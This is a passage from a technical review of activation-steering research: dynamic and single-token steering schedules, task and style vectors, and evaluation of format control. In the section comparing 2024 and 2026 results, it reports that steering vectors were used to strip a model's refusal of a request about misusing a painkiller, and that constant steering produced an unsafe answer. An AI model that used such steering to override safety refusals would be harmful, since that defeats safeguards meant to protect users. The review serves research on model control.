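The experiments combined nine languages with 14 behaviours in nine models. Each score is the harmonic mean of ratings for language, behaviour and, in most cases, relevance to the question, so a low rating on any one of them pulls the score down sharply. Constant strength scored 49.6 out of 100, gates trained separately for each property 64.8, prompting 72.4, and gates trained together 82.5. On general-knowledge tests with two Llama models, accuracy was 70.7 per cent without steering, 63.9 per cent with the jointly trained gates and 41.6 per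 cent with two constant vectors.

Gurgurov and colleagues criticise Dyn for needing two model runs per step and for ignoring how one property's vector changes the activations that another acts on. They also note that Scalena's group tested only one model. The gap between 64.8 and 82.5 supports the point about interactions, since the directions are the same and only the training of the gates differs. The larger gap between constant and varying strength is harder to interpret, because the gates were trained on sample answers that showed the desired properties, while the constant vectors had only a single strength chosen by search. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the training rather than from varying the strength.

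## When is steering a single token enough for a whole answer?

*Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* found that injecting a vector only at the first generation step almost never changed the language of an answer. Two years later, Zhu and Zhu injected vectors only at that step in four newer models. This often kept much of the control that constant steering gives, and it did less harm to the models' other abilities. The two groups tested different behaviours and judged success differently, which explains much of the disagreement but not all of it.

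Zhu and Zhu used general steering directions built from contrasts, such as polite and impolite sentences, rather than from worked examples of a task. Their results show how long the effect of an injection can last, but they are only indirect evidence about task vectors.

### One token, five tokens or all of them

Zhu and Zhu 
introduce Prefix Steering, which steers a fixed number of tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. With a length of one, it steers only that token, and the model generates the whole answer without further steering. With a length of five, it also steers the first four generated tokens. They compared both lengths with constant steering, a system-prompt instruction to show the behaviour, and no steering. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and models from OLMo 3, another open family, with 7 and 32 billion.

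| Task | Test prompts | What counts as success | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | harmful requests | a refusal, or an answer with no real help | MMLU-Pro |
| Sentiment | negative sentences | a clearly positive answer | MMLU-Pro |
| Politeness | impolite sentences | a respectful, courteous answer | MMLU-Pro |
| Boxed answer | mathematics problems | a last line reading "The answer is" plus the answer in a LaTeX box | accuracy on the same problems |
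| Plain answer | mathematics problems | the same line with the answer in plain text | accuracy on the same problems |

MMLU-Pro is a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the mathematics problems come from a set called MATH-500. To get a direction for each of the first three tasks, Zhu and Zhu averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token over 100 examples of the behaviour, did the same for 100 examples of its opposite, and took the difference between the two averages. For the format tasks, they did the same with 50 problems, comparing each with and without the format instruction. They injected each direction in two ways, by adding it to the state and by using COAST, which turns the state to a chosen angle from the direction without changing the state's length.

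A language model judged the answers and, unlike the classifiers in the 2024 study, counted unintelligible ones as failures.

The group chose the layer and strength for each model and task on 50 examples. They tried nine layers, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through the model. When adding the direction, they tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the model's activations. They picked the setting with the most control among those that kept at least 80 per cent of the unsteered capability score.

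### Imitating an extra prompt token

An instruction such as "be polite" also appears only at the start, in the prompt, but influences the whole answer. Zhu and Zhu therefore asked whether changing an existing token could affect attention in the same way as adding a new one.

Consider one attention head and one token that attends to the prompt. Let h be that token's state and q its query. Before rescaling, the head gives an earlier token j the weight

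a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a key. The head's output is

o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j

Adding a prompt token p after the last input token t adds a_p v_p to the upper sum and a_p to the lower one. Changing t instead gives the same output if its new weight and value are

a′_t = a_t + a_p and v′_t = (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

Values are vectors, but this example uses single numbers for simplicity. Suppose t has weight 1 and value 0, and p has weight 3 and value 8. The changed t then needs weight 4 and value 6, since 4 × 6 = 1 × 0 + 3 × 8.

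Both the key and the value of t depend on its state, so one added vector r has to correct both. Zhu and Zhu build r in two parts. One part moves the state of t towards that of p by the fraction a_p / (a_t + a_p), which is three quarters in the example, and this produces the right value. The other part is a multiple of a direction z that the head's value matrix W_V maps to zero. Adding it leaves the value unchanged but alters the key, and the right multiple produces the right weight. The theorem follows: if some z satisfies W_V z = 0 and q · W_K z ≠ 0, there is an r for which

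o_steer(h) = o_prompt(h)

The condition is probably easy to meet, because a value matrix typically reduces thousands of numbers to about a hundred and so maps many directions to zero.

Later tokens in the answer have different queries. Zhu and Zhu prove that the same r still gives an exact match if the difference between the new query and q is at right angles to both W_K(h_p − h_t) and W_K r. For other queries, the error is at most proportional to their distance from the set of queries that meet this condition. With more prompt tokens or more steered tokens, the difference generally has to be at right angles to more directions, so the set shrinks. On 100 examples with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, more tokens of either kind tended to make the match less accurate. Steering more positions therefore doesn't necessarily imitate a prompt better. The theory omits normalisation and positional information,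 which the real model includes.

None of this proves that one injection will control a freely generated answer. The theorem covers a single head in a single layer and assumes all other states stay fixed. In a real run, the injection changes the inputs to higher layers, and once it changes a generated word, the prompted and steered models are continuing different texts.

All the heads in a layer also have to share one r. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which the number that determines a token's value in one head determines its attention weight in the other. Each head has an r that works for it, but no r works for both. (Errors in different heads can cancel when the layer combines their outputs, so matching every head isn't always necessary.)

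The r in the theorem depends on the exact prompt and text, whereas the experiments use one average direction for every question. Zhu and Zhu call the two kinds of vector "highly correlated" in the main text but describe only partial alignment in the appendix. The theorem makes lasting control plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

### One strong injection for many weak ones

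If one token is to do the work of many, it presumably needs a stronger injection. Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for how much stronger. Suppose constant steering adds λr at every position in a set S, and a single injection adds βr at one of those positions, j. Their effects on a head's output are closest, to a first approximation, when

β* = λ · Σ_(i∈S) a_i / a_j

where the a_i are the attention weights before steering. Shifting the value of token i by a fixed amount affects the output in proportion to the attention that i receives. The rule therefore gives the single position enough strength to make up for the attention that the others would have received.

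If five positions have weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, and λ = 0.1, then injecting only at the first position requires β* = 0.1 × 8/4 = 0.2. Injecting at any one of the others requires 0.1 × 8/1 = 0.8. If all five weights were equal, β* would be 0.5. A position that gets little attention from later tokens thus needs a very strong injection. The match is exact if adding r leaves the attention weights unchanged. Otherwise, the error is bounded by a multiple of how much r changes the attention score.

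Zhu and Zhu tested the rule on 100 harmful requests by comparing a single injection with steering at 128 positions at strength 0.1. Of the strengths they tried, β* gave the smallest average error in the attention output.

The behavioural tests did not use β* to set the strength, for good reasons. Repeated injections also change the states of later tokens, which the rule holds fixed, and a perfect imitation of constant steering might reproduce its damage too. Long answers are a further difficulty because the set S grows with every new token under constant steering. β* therefore usually rises as the answer gets longer, but a single injection keeps its initial strength.

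### Control against capability

The group first varied how long they steered the 7-billion-parameter OLMo towards safe answers. Steering only a short prefix of the answer kept most of the safety that constant steering achieved and preserved more accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Steering for longer made the answers only modestly safer and reduced accuracy further. Steering more strongly could partly compensate for a shorter prefix, but under constant steering it improved safety little and reduced accuracy substantially.

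Across all four models, all five tasks and both injection methods, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of constant steering, with less loss of capability. Constant steering still gave stronger control in some cases, so "enough" here means a better balance between control and capability, not always an equal effect. Compared with prompting, steering did better on safety and plain answers, while prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers.

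On the same OLMo model, Zhu and Zhu also tried schedules that weaken the vector gradually, as *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* recommends, and two, Dyn and ACT, that adapt the strength to the text. ACT steers harder when a small classifier detects less of the desired behaviour in the model's current state. Single-token steering generally preserved the most capability, while steering five tokens gave more control but preserved less capability. Several of the other schedules achieved more control on particular tasks, but none was consistently better on both measures. The exponential schedule halved the vector's strength only about every 89 tokens, so in a short answer it is closer to constant steering than to a brief injection.

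Two features of the design may have favoured short injections. The tested strengths increase by factors of ten, so if constant steering works best at 0.4, the nearest options are 0.1, which is too weak, and 1, which may reduce capability below the 80 per cent limit. Every direction also comes from the last prompt token, where Prefix Steering begins, but constant steering adds the same direction to hundreds of generated tokens whose states may be quite different. Scalena and colleagues avoided this mismatch by computing a new vector for each step. On the other hand, short injections might do even better with vectors trained to act on the prompt alone, as in *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, than with Zhu and Zhu's simple averages.

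### A format chosen before the reasoning

Safety is a weak test of whether an injection's effect lasts, because almost any model would continue with a refusal after "Sorry, I cannot". In Zhu and Zhu's main example, a user asks how to make a dangerous drug, and after one injection the model writes "Sorry" and goes on to refuse.

The format tasks are much more demanding because the model must first work through a mathematics problem, using up to 4,096 tokens, and the judge checks only the format of the last line. The phrase "The answer is" does not count if it appears earlier in the solution, nor does a correctly formatted line with more text after it. Zhu and Zhu report that short injections, including single-token ones, still worked on these tasks. An injection made before the first word of the reasoning could therefore influence how the model wrote its last line.

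An effect that simply faded from token to token could hardly do this. To analyse their own method of choosing which tokens to steer, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that the alignment s between the model's state and the target behaves, apart from random variation, like

s_(t+1) = φ s_t + (1 − φ) s₀ + g m_t

Here s₀ is the unsteered level, g is the effect of one injection, m_t is 1 if the method steers token t and 0 otherwise, and φ < 1 is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token. After n tokens, a single injection contributes g φ^(n−1). Even with φ = 0.95, less than 1 per cent of the effect remains after 100 tokens. This decay may describe toxicity or emotion in running text reasonably well, but something longer-lasting must maintain a format throughout a worked solution.

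The altered cache entries at the last prompt token are one possible explanation. Alternatively, the injection might change the solution's style from the beginning, such as how much mathematical markup the model uses, and the last line might then follow that style. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The four-way test described earlier could do so.

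The results for plain answers are more informative than those for boxed answers. Zhu and Zhu suspect that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use a box would change little. That would explain why prompting worked well for boxed answers and less well for plain ones. If they are right, the success of steering on plain answers shows that it can override a model's existing tendency as well as reinforce it.

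This result differs from Li's word chains, where a vector from the last colon restored the antonym but not the company that followed. Both vectors come from the end of the prompt and would have to affect something later, but the word-chain vector has more to convey. The mathematics problem is still in the prompt and the model can often solve it unaided, so the format direction only needs to influence the choice between two ways of writing the result. The word-chain vector has to specify a second operation that nothing in the bare prompt suggests. A single injection may therefore be enough to set the form of an answer but not to convey a task with several parts.

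### Why did one step fail in 2024?

The first-step schedule, Start, injects at the same position as one-token Prefix Steering, but most other things differ.

| | Start (2024) | Prefix Steering (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral 7B Instruct | two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models |
| Behaviours | four languages, safe and unsafe answers, formal and informal answers | safety, positive sentiment, politeness, two answer formats |
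| Place of injection | every attention head in every layer | residual stream at one layer |
| Strength | a common range of values, up to 4 | chosen for each model, task and method |
| Main question | does the answer show the property? | how much control is possible for a given loss of capability? |

The last row partly explains the conflict. A method that gives up some control to preserve accuracy can do well in Zhu and Zhu's comparison but poorly in one based mainly on control.

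The results also depend on which behaviours are tested. Start did well only on safety and formality, which Mistral's answers already show without steering. Three of Zhu and Zhu's five tasks also steer towards behaviour that models trained as assistants tend to show anyway, namely refusing harmful requests, being positive and being polite. They did not test steering towards harmful, negative or rude answers. Scalena and colleagues did try to produce unsafe answers, and one of their examples shows how steering a single step can fail. Asked about misusing a painkiller, the unsteered model began "I cannot answer that question". With Start it began "To answer your question directly, it is important to note", but the classifier still rated the answer safe at every strength from 1 to 4. Constant steering made the answer unsafe at strength 1. The single injection removed the refusal from the opening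 words, but the model then returned to its usual caution.

Default behaviour can't be the whole explanation, though, because Start did sometimes produce answers in French and Spanish. The opening words of the answers about desert biomes suggest why:

| Target | Strength of Start | Opening | Rest of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | "Due to the arid climate" | English |
| French | 1 | "1. Hot and Dry Deserts" | English |
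| French | 2 | "Deux types de biomes" | French |
| Spanish | 1 | "Dessert biomes are extreme ecosystems" | English |
| Spanish | 1.5 | "Dos tipos de biomas" | Spanish |
| Chinese | 2 | "1. Hot and Dry Deserts" | English |

After a single injection, the model continued in the target language when the first word clearly belonged to that language, and in English when the opening could also begin an English answer. In the Chinese case, the answer began with "1." and continued in English. The injection may well have produced the right first token, since the model's answer also begins with "1." when the prompt contains Chinese examples, but that token doesn't indicate the language. Constant steering at the same strength also began with "1." but then continued in Chinese. In this study, the language of the answer apparently depended mostly on the word the injection produced and little on whatever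 remained in the cache. That fits the word route well, but the evidence is a pattern in the answers to one question.

The choice of strength explains some of the failures in the table, but average success on language remained close to zero across the range that Scalena and colleagues tried. More strength did not help the Italian example either. The model wrote "due deserts and arid deserts" at strength 3 and returned to ordinary English at strength 4. For informality, a request about inviting someone out produced "Wanna go somewhere with ya?" at strength 1, but "yawn I'd be happy to accompany you" at strength 4, which is one odd word followed by the model's normal style. Choosing a strength for each task, as Zhu and Zhu did, would avoid some failures, but the 2024 results give little reason to think it would have made language steering work in general.

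Where the vector is injected could also matter, but this is a guess. The vectors of Scalena and colleagues were largest from the middle layers upwards, and changes there alter fewer of the keys and values that later tokens can use. Zhu and Zhu chose the best of nine layers, which may have let their injections act more through the cache. Scalena's software may also have discarded the altered cache entries after the first step. Neither group varied the place of injection while keeping the vector, behaviour and model the same. Zhu and Zhu used Dyn only to set the strength of their own directions, so their test of it did not repeat the earlier experiment.

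The effect of the model is just as uncertain. Zhu and Zhu's results come from two model families and four sizes, so they are unlikely to reflect a peculiarity of one model. Mistral could still be harder to redirect with a single injection, or more likely to answer in English. The two studies share no models, and safety is the only behaviour both tested.

A fairly small experiment would settle much of this. It would steer only the last prompt token towards French or Chinese in Mistral, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, and force every answer to begin with "1." so that the first token carries no information about the language. If the two newer models continued in the target language and Mistral did not, the model would be the likely cause. If all three continued in English, a single injection would seem to change the language only when the first word can indicate it, and the success on answer formats would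 need a different explanation.

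## Do vectors for formality, style, detoxification and format work on whole texts?

Researchers have used vectors to change the style of sentences, emails and essays. A formal text, unlike a list of antonyms, doesn't need a particular word in a particular place. Researchers usually add the vector throughout the answer and give the whole text a single score, so their results are good evidence that repeated injection can change a text's style. They are weak evidence about how long the effect of a single injection lasts.

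### From pairs of sentences to a vector

In-context vectors are the version of a task vector designed mainly for open-ended text. Two later papers re-ran the method. According to *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the vector comes from pairs of positive and negative examples. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) adds that the method applies principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to the differences between the paired examples.

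Suppose x_i is a toxic sentence and y_i a neutral paraphrase of it. If h stands for the model's activation, the difference for that pair is

d_i = h(y_i) − h(x_i)

Both sentences are about the same thing, so the subtraction should mostly cancel the subject and leave the change in tone. The analysis turns these differences into a direction v for each layer, and the method then adds it to the activation a at a chosen strength λ:

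a ← a + λv, with λ > 0

The method therefore stores one vector per layer, whereas Hendel's method stores a single vector.

Li, Xu and colleagues had to set λ by hand for each task, trying values from 0.0001 to 1 and then searching more finely between 0.01 and 0.1. They tested the method with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on nine text-classification tasks, where each answer is a short label such as "positive" or "Sports". Average accuracy was 58.1 per cent zero-shot, 64.4 with in-context vectors, 66.2 with Hendel's task vectors and 76.4 with examples in the prompt. In-context vectors recovered 35 per cent of the gain from examples, and Hendel's task vectors recovered 44 per cent.

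Li, Xu and colleagues tested in-context vectors on classification, which the vectors were not designed for. Because there were no paraphrases, they used each question as the negative example and its label as the positive one. The difference between a film review and the word "positive" includes much more than the task. On news topics, the smallest strength they tried worked best, and it raised accuracy only from 70.2 to 72.4 per cent. Their own method, which learns separate strengths for each layer, averaged 75.1 per cent, but they warn that extending it to open-ended text would not be simple.

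The performance of in-context vectors on the same task can depend on how the examples are written. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) tested them on capitalisation with two example templates. The vectors did no better than the unsteered model with one template and markedly better with the other. A poor result may therefore be due to the template rather than the method, whatever the length of the answer.

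### Rewriting toxic sentences

Chytas and Singh compared several methods on ParaDetox, a collection of more than 10,000 toxic sentences with neutral paraphrases written by crowd workers. The model has to rewrite each sentence politely without changing its meaning. A classifier scores toxicity (lower is better), and Rouge measures how much wording two texts share, as a rough check that the content is preserved.

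| Method | Toxicity | Rouge |
|---|---|---|
| Original toxic sentences | 84.58 | – |
| Llama 2 7B without examples | 71.60 | 73.15 |
| Examples in the prompt | 66.81 | 74.19 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 49.94 | 57.32 |
| In-context vectors | 39.54 | 65.97 |
| Chytas and Singh's method | 37.66 | 61.27 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Chytas and Singh base their own method on the observation that, at certain layers, a model's activations for related texts gather in one region, which they call an attractor. They average the activations of toxic sentences at layer 16 and subtract that average from every token's activation there during generation. Unlike in-context vectors, this method requires no neutral sentences.

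In-context vectors lowered toxicity by 32 points, while examples in the prompt (ICL) lowered it by only 5. By the measure used for word tasks, the vectors recovered about 670 per cent of the ICL gain, which mainly shows that ICL is a poor reference here. The base model's high overlap and high toxicity suggest that it often copied the sentence with few changes, and that examples did little to prevent this.

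Overlap fell by 7 points with in-context vectors and by 12 with Chytas and Singh's method. Some loss is unavoidable, because a polite version has to replace the swear words. Chytas and Singh describe doing without neutral sentences as a gain in performance, which is true for toxicity but not for overlap. A plain average of toxic sentences also contains whatever they share with other English sentences, so subtracting it may remove more than the toxicity. LoRA had the lowest overlap, which is odd because it trained on the dataset. Fine-tuning could probably score higher.

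The four printed rewrites are good. One toxic comment praising Nicaraguan coffee became "I can confirm that the coffee from Nicaragua is excellent." Another, in which the writer needs "change", became "I need to change my life", which adds a detail. Each rewrite is 6 to 12 words long, and the original sentence is in the prompt. The task resembles capitalizing a string of letters, where the model can follow its input from beginning to end.

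Other detoxification tests let the model freely continue a given opening, but these continuations are short too. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) follows an established set-up. The model writes 20 tokens, which leaves little room for an effect to wear off, and the whole continuation receives one toxicity score.

### Style in paragraphs and emails

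An early study of longer answers was Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*. They worked with Alpaca-7B, a model built on the first LLaMA, and gave it 99 prompts, of which 50 asked for facts and 49 invited opinions or descriptions. To make a vector for a style s, they subtracted the average activation for all the other styles in the dataset from the average for s:

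v_s = ā_s − ā_others

They then added λv_s at layers 18 to 20 while the model generated text. The styles came from restaurant reviews, emotional Reddit comments, and Shakespeare paired with modern translations.

Classifiers detected the intended sentiment or emotion more strongly in the steered answers to the open prompts, and positive sentiment was easier to produce than negative. Answers to factual questions hardly changed. Konen and colleagues see this as an advantage, since there is no obvious reason to answer a question about the boiling point of water joyfully. How well a style vector works therefore also depends on how much the style of an answer can vary for a given prompt.

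The Shakespeare vector produced a 64-word definition of happiness that begins plainly and is still archaic in its last clause. This is only one example, but it shows that a style can last through a long sentence under continued steering. Other samples have faults that a single style score can miss. A vector for positive reviews, applied to a question about family life in 1980, produced an answer largely about breakfast, lunch and dinner. The restaurant reviews had evidently added food to the vector as well as praise. With a vector for sadness, the model described a fictional character as a woman with a "sadly sadly sadly" and kept repeating the word. A sentiment classifier could well score both answers as successes.

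In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) mainly asked whether a vector taken from text can also change images, but they first checked a formality vector on text. They used UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates both text and images. They derived the vector from 100 pairs of sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go", and added it at every generated token.

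In an email inviting a friend to dinner, steering towards colloquial language produced an opening with "Hey" and "I'm so excited", while steering the other way produced "Dear" and "I am writing to extend a warm invitation". Across twenty prompts for messages to a friend, the vector reduced the total number of contractions from 49 to 0. This count shows more about whether the effect lasts through a whole text than most style scores do, because a total of zero means that no contractions appeared even late in a message, whereas an average could hide a few near the end.

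The vector also had limits. It changed formality little when the model described a bowl of fruit, similar to what Konen and colleagues found with factual prompts. At high strength it also altered the content, so that the formal version of an apology for a noisy party included the claim that "the noise was not my fault". An apology that denies responsibility fails even if its tone is right, and neither a contraction count nor a formality classifier would detect that failure.

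Zeng and colleagues systematically measured steering for eight properties, such as emotion and age, but not for formality. Another language model compared each steered text with an unsteered one and chose the text that showed more of the property. They told it to ignore quality, so a text that merely repeated the property could still win. The steering effect on text peaked at about 40 per cent of the largest strength they tried. By then fluency had dropped to about three quarters of its normal level, and it collapsed at higher strengths.

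### What counts as formal?

Removing contractions doesn't necessarily make a text formal. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of GYAFC, a standard dataset that pairs informal sentences from Yahoo Answers with formal rewrites. A conventional classifier accepted 91.1 per cent of the roughly 100,000 sentences labelled formal. Yu and colleagues then had GPT-4o check a sample of 1,000 against a stricter definition, which requires features such as hedging ("it appears that"), nouns in place of verbs, or the passive voice. Only 98 passed, and the other 902 were informal or "casual", meaning grammatically clean but relaxed.

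The cause seems to be that annotators wrote the formal sentences by editing informal ones, often by correcting the spelling and removing slang. This made the sentences more formal, but not necessarily formal. Human raters in the original dataset study gave the rewrites an average formality score of only 0.38 on a scale from −3 to 3.

Yu and colleagues also found that this affects models trained on the labels. The small model GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.06 out of 1 at turning informal sentences into formal ones after fine-tuning on GYAFC, and 0.88 after fine-tuning on their new dataset, which has informal, casual and formal versions of each sentence. It scored 0.83 after training on informal sentences paired with GPT-4o's formal rewrites, without casual versions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having properly formal targets.

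Their definition is debatable. They regard "Blue is my favorite color" as informal in an official statement because it expresses an opinion, but many readers would find it neutral. Still, if the true share of formal sentences is between 10 and 91 per cent, "formal" in these labels often means little more than "tidied up". A vector built from such pairs would presumably make a model tidy up its text too, and a classifier trained on the same labels would then score that text as formal.

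A model's default style also matters when testing how long an injection's effect lasts. Models trained as assistants already write tidily, as Mistral did in the comparison of injection schedules, so a tidy ending wouldn't show that the injection was still working. Steering towards informality or strict formality is a better test.

### Vectors made from written instructions

A program can often check exactly whether a text follows a required format. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) made vectors for output formats, lengths and the presence or absence of particular words. They derived each vector from pairs of prompts that differ only in an instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a request for JSON, and used no worked examples.

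For N such pairs, let x_i be the residual stream at the last prompt token without the instruction and x_i⁺ the same with it. The average difference is

v = (1/N) Σ (x_i⁺ − x_i)

and dividing it by its length gives a direction u. Averaging over many requests should remove Messi and leave the format. When Stolfo and colleagues looked at which tokens these directions favour, the JSON vector favoured opening brackets and "json", and the German one favoured common German words such as "die".

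They add cu at one layer, at every token position. They chose this schedule because earlier work had found that models drift away from instructions as an answer gets longer. For formats, they set the strength at each position by

c = z̄ − x · u

where x is the current state and z̄ is the average value of x⁺ · u in prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 8 and the current state has a value of 3 along u, the method adds 5. If the state later reaches 7.5 unaided, it adds only 0.5, and if the state reaches 9 it subtracts 1. The vector therefore weakens automatically when the model's state already points far enough towards the format.

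Stolfo and colleagues tested Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Mistral 7B. The format test had 163 prompts with instructions such as answering in lower case, wrapping the answer in quotation marks or replying in a given language.

| Is the instruction in the prompt? | Accuracy without steering | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| No | about 10 per cent | rises to about 30 per cent in all four models |
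| Yes | 60 to 90 per cent | notable gain in two of the four models |

The 10 per cent comes from answers that meet the requirement by accident, for example by containing no commas. The vector alone produced very roughly a quarter to two fifths of the gain from the written instruction, so it conveys the format much less reliably than one sentence in the prompt. The average combines large improvements on some instructions, such as writing in lower case, with small ones on others. It may also include instructions for which Stolfo and colleagues applied no steering, because they skipped it whenever no layer helped in preliminary tests.

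When the prompt already contains the instruction, the vector can only help the model follow it more consistently. The gain in that case would be expected if models drift from instructions and repeated injection counteracts the drift, but an effect on the first few words could also explain it.

### Lower case, three sentences and a closing mark

What a vector must do late in the answer depends on the requirement. Lower case and formality apply throughout the text, so a vector that pushes steadily in one direction suits both, and the words already written help to maintain them.

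Length is different because the right action depends on how much the model has already written. Suppose a vector changes only the probability p that the model stops after each sentence, and p stays the same throughout. The average answer then has 1/p sentences. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 shortens the average from five sentences to two, which looks like good control. For an instruction to write at most three sentences, the failure rate falls from 51 to 12.5 per cent. But if the instruction asks for exactly three, the probability of success is

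(1 − p)² p

which is never higher than 15 per cent, whatever the value of p. To do better, the model has to keep count, and the vector has to make it act on the count.

Stolfo and colleagues therefore treated length as a matter of degree, trying several fixed strengths and counting the words or sentences in each answer. They report that steering can bring answers closer to a required length, but a constant push of the kind just described could also make answers shorter. Zeng and colleagues changed length without intending to. Their vector was made from sharp and pixelated images, so it could not have specified a number of words, yet it turned one detailed 65-word description into a vague 36-word one. Other directions of the same size, including random ones, left answers at 57 to 73 words.

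Output length can still be a useful sign of how long an effect lasts when the injection happens only once. The model produces its stop token last, so a change in length means the injection affected a late prediction, either through the cache or through the text generated in between. For example, Belitsky and colleagues more than doubled a small model's average output length with a single cache edit.

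Some formats require the model to write something specific at the end of its answer. To wrap an answer in quotation marks, for example, it must write one mark at the start and another at the end, possibly hundreds of words later. The opening mark stays in the text as a cue. A required last line has no such cue, which makes the success of short injections on boxed and plain mathematical answers notable. For this kind of format, the vector only needs to have an effect on the last line.

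Rules about particular words have a similar asymmetry. An answer can, in its first sentence, satisfy a rule to include a given word, even if the vector has no effect after that, but it can break a rule to avoid a word at any point. Averaging over both kinds of rule would mix a test that barely measures how long the vector's effect lasts with one that depends on it.

### How a single score can hide fading

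Most of the texts in these studies are short, and every score covers the text as a whole.

| Source | Typical text | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| Chytas and Singh, ParaDetox | one sentence, 6 to 12 words in the printed rewrites | the rewrite |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | 20 tokens | the continuation |
| Yu and colleagues, GYAFC | one sentence of 10 to 11 words | the sentence |
| Konen and colleagues | about 30 to 65 words in the examples printed in full | the answer |
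| Zeng and colleagues, eight judged properties | two or three sentences, at most 96 tokens | a steered answer compared with an unsteered one |
| Stolfo and colleagues | anything from a list of facts to an essay | the answer, as a pass or a failure |

None of these scores measures the beginning and end of a text separately. This hardly matters for a ten-word sentence, but a vector can score well on an email or an essay even if its effect disappears halfway through.

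Scoring whole texts can hide a vector's effect wearing off partway through. Suppose a model with a formality vector writes a ten-sentence email about hiring a hall. It begins "Dear Ms Hart, I am writing to enquire whether the hall is available", but the effect wears off after five sentences, and the email ends "so yeah, gimme a shout if that's cool". A classifier rates each of the first five sentences 0.9 for formality and each of the last five 0.2. If its score for the whole email is close to the average, about 0.55, the email counts as formal under the usual threshold of 0.5. If all the test emails follow this pattern, the success rate is 100 per cent.

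A mildly formal email that scores 0.55 in every sentence would get the same overall score, so the score can't distinguish a weak effect that lasts from a strong one that fades. Comparing the half-formal email with an unsteered version, as Zeng's judge does for other properties, wouldn't help. If every unsteered sentence scored 0.2, the half-formal email would still be clearly more formal.

Scoring the halves separately gives 0.9 and 0.2, which shows the drop in formality. Unsteered emails also need to be scored in parts, because emails often open and close with set phrases and are more relaxed in between. If an unsteered email scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 in its beginning, middle and end, and a steered one scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, steering adds 0.4 throughout, even though the steered email's score dips in the middle. A comparison with emails prompted by an instruction to write formally would also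 help, since it would show how much formality a competent writer of such emails maintains.

Some of Stolfo's checks avoid the problem because a single late mistake fails them. An answer meant to be in lower case fails if a capital appears in its last sentence, and one meant to have no commas fails if it contains any. A long answer that passes is therefore evidence that the format lasted. A failure is harder to interpret, because an answer that ignored the format from the start gets the same score as one that slipped in its final line. Recording where the first violation occurs would separate the two with no extra work.

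Konen et al., Zeng et al., Stolfo et al., and Chytas and Singh all kept steering while the model generated text, so even a perfect score at every position would not show how long the effect of a single injection lasts.

One experiment by Chytas and Singh does address fading, though in models that describe images. Earlier work had found that such models attend less to the picture as the description grows, and that the description starts to include things that are not in the picture. Chytas and Singh computed a vector for the picture at the first generation step and added it again at every later step. In two models, this significantly reduced the number of invented objects without changing the length of the descriptions. If this explanation is right, information present at the first step had been losing influence, and adding it again restored some of what was lost. Chytas and Singh also scored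 each description as a whole, so the result does not show whether the improvement came in the later sentences, where the fading should have been worst.

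## How much of the single-token gain survives in translations, summaries and worked solutions?

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested one method on both one-token and longer answers in Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks with one-token labels, the method recovered about 62 per cent of the gain from examples. It recovered at most 29 per cent on translations, 24 per cent on summaries and 23 per cent on school mathematics problems. The studies of style don't allow this comparison, because they score whole texts without testing the same vectors on one-token answers.

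### A different vector for each question

The method, which Kwon and colleagues call the Linear Task Vector, changes the final-layer state at the last token, from which the model computes its scores for the next token. Let h_zs(x) be that state when the model reads question x alone, and h_icl(x) the state when worked examples precede the question. The examples cause the change

y(x) = h_icl(x) − h_zs(x)

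Adding y(x) to h_zs(x) would reproduce the model's prediction with examples exactly. But computing y(x) means running the model with the examples, which a task vector is supposed to make unnecessary. The method therefore learns to predict the change from h_zs(x). The group ran 256 training questions with and without 30 examples, recorded both states, and found the matrix W that minimises

Σ_j ‖y_j − W h_j‖² + λ‖W‖²

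where h_j is the state for training question j without examples. This is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large entries in W. The penalty is necessary because W has millions of entries, far more than 256 questions can determine. A formula gives the solution directly, and the training questions need no correct answers.

Suppose each state were a single number, and two training questions had states 2 and 4, which the examples raised by 1 and 2 respectively. With λ = 5, W would be (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (2² + 4² + 5) = 0.4. For a new question with state 6, the method would add 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. A constant vector equal to the average change would add 1.5 to every question's state.

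The Linear Task Vector is therefore a task vector only in a loose sense, because Kwon and colleagues store a matrix and use it to compute a new vector for each question. At the final layer, the vector needs to vary with the question. When the researchers used the average change as one constant vector, accuracy on labels was 55.7 per cent, below the model's zero-shot score of 63.5 per cent. In the same comparison, the matrix scored 75.2 per cent and a small network trained by gradient descent scored 77.7 per cent.

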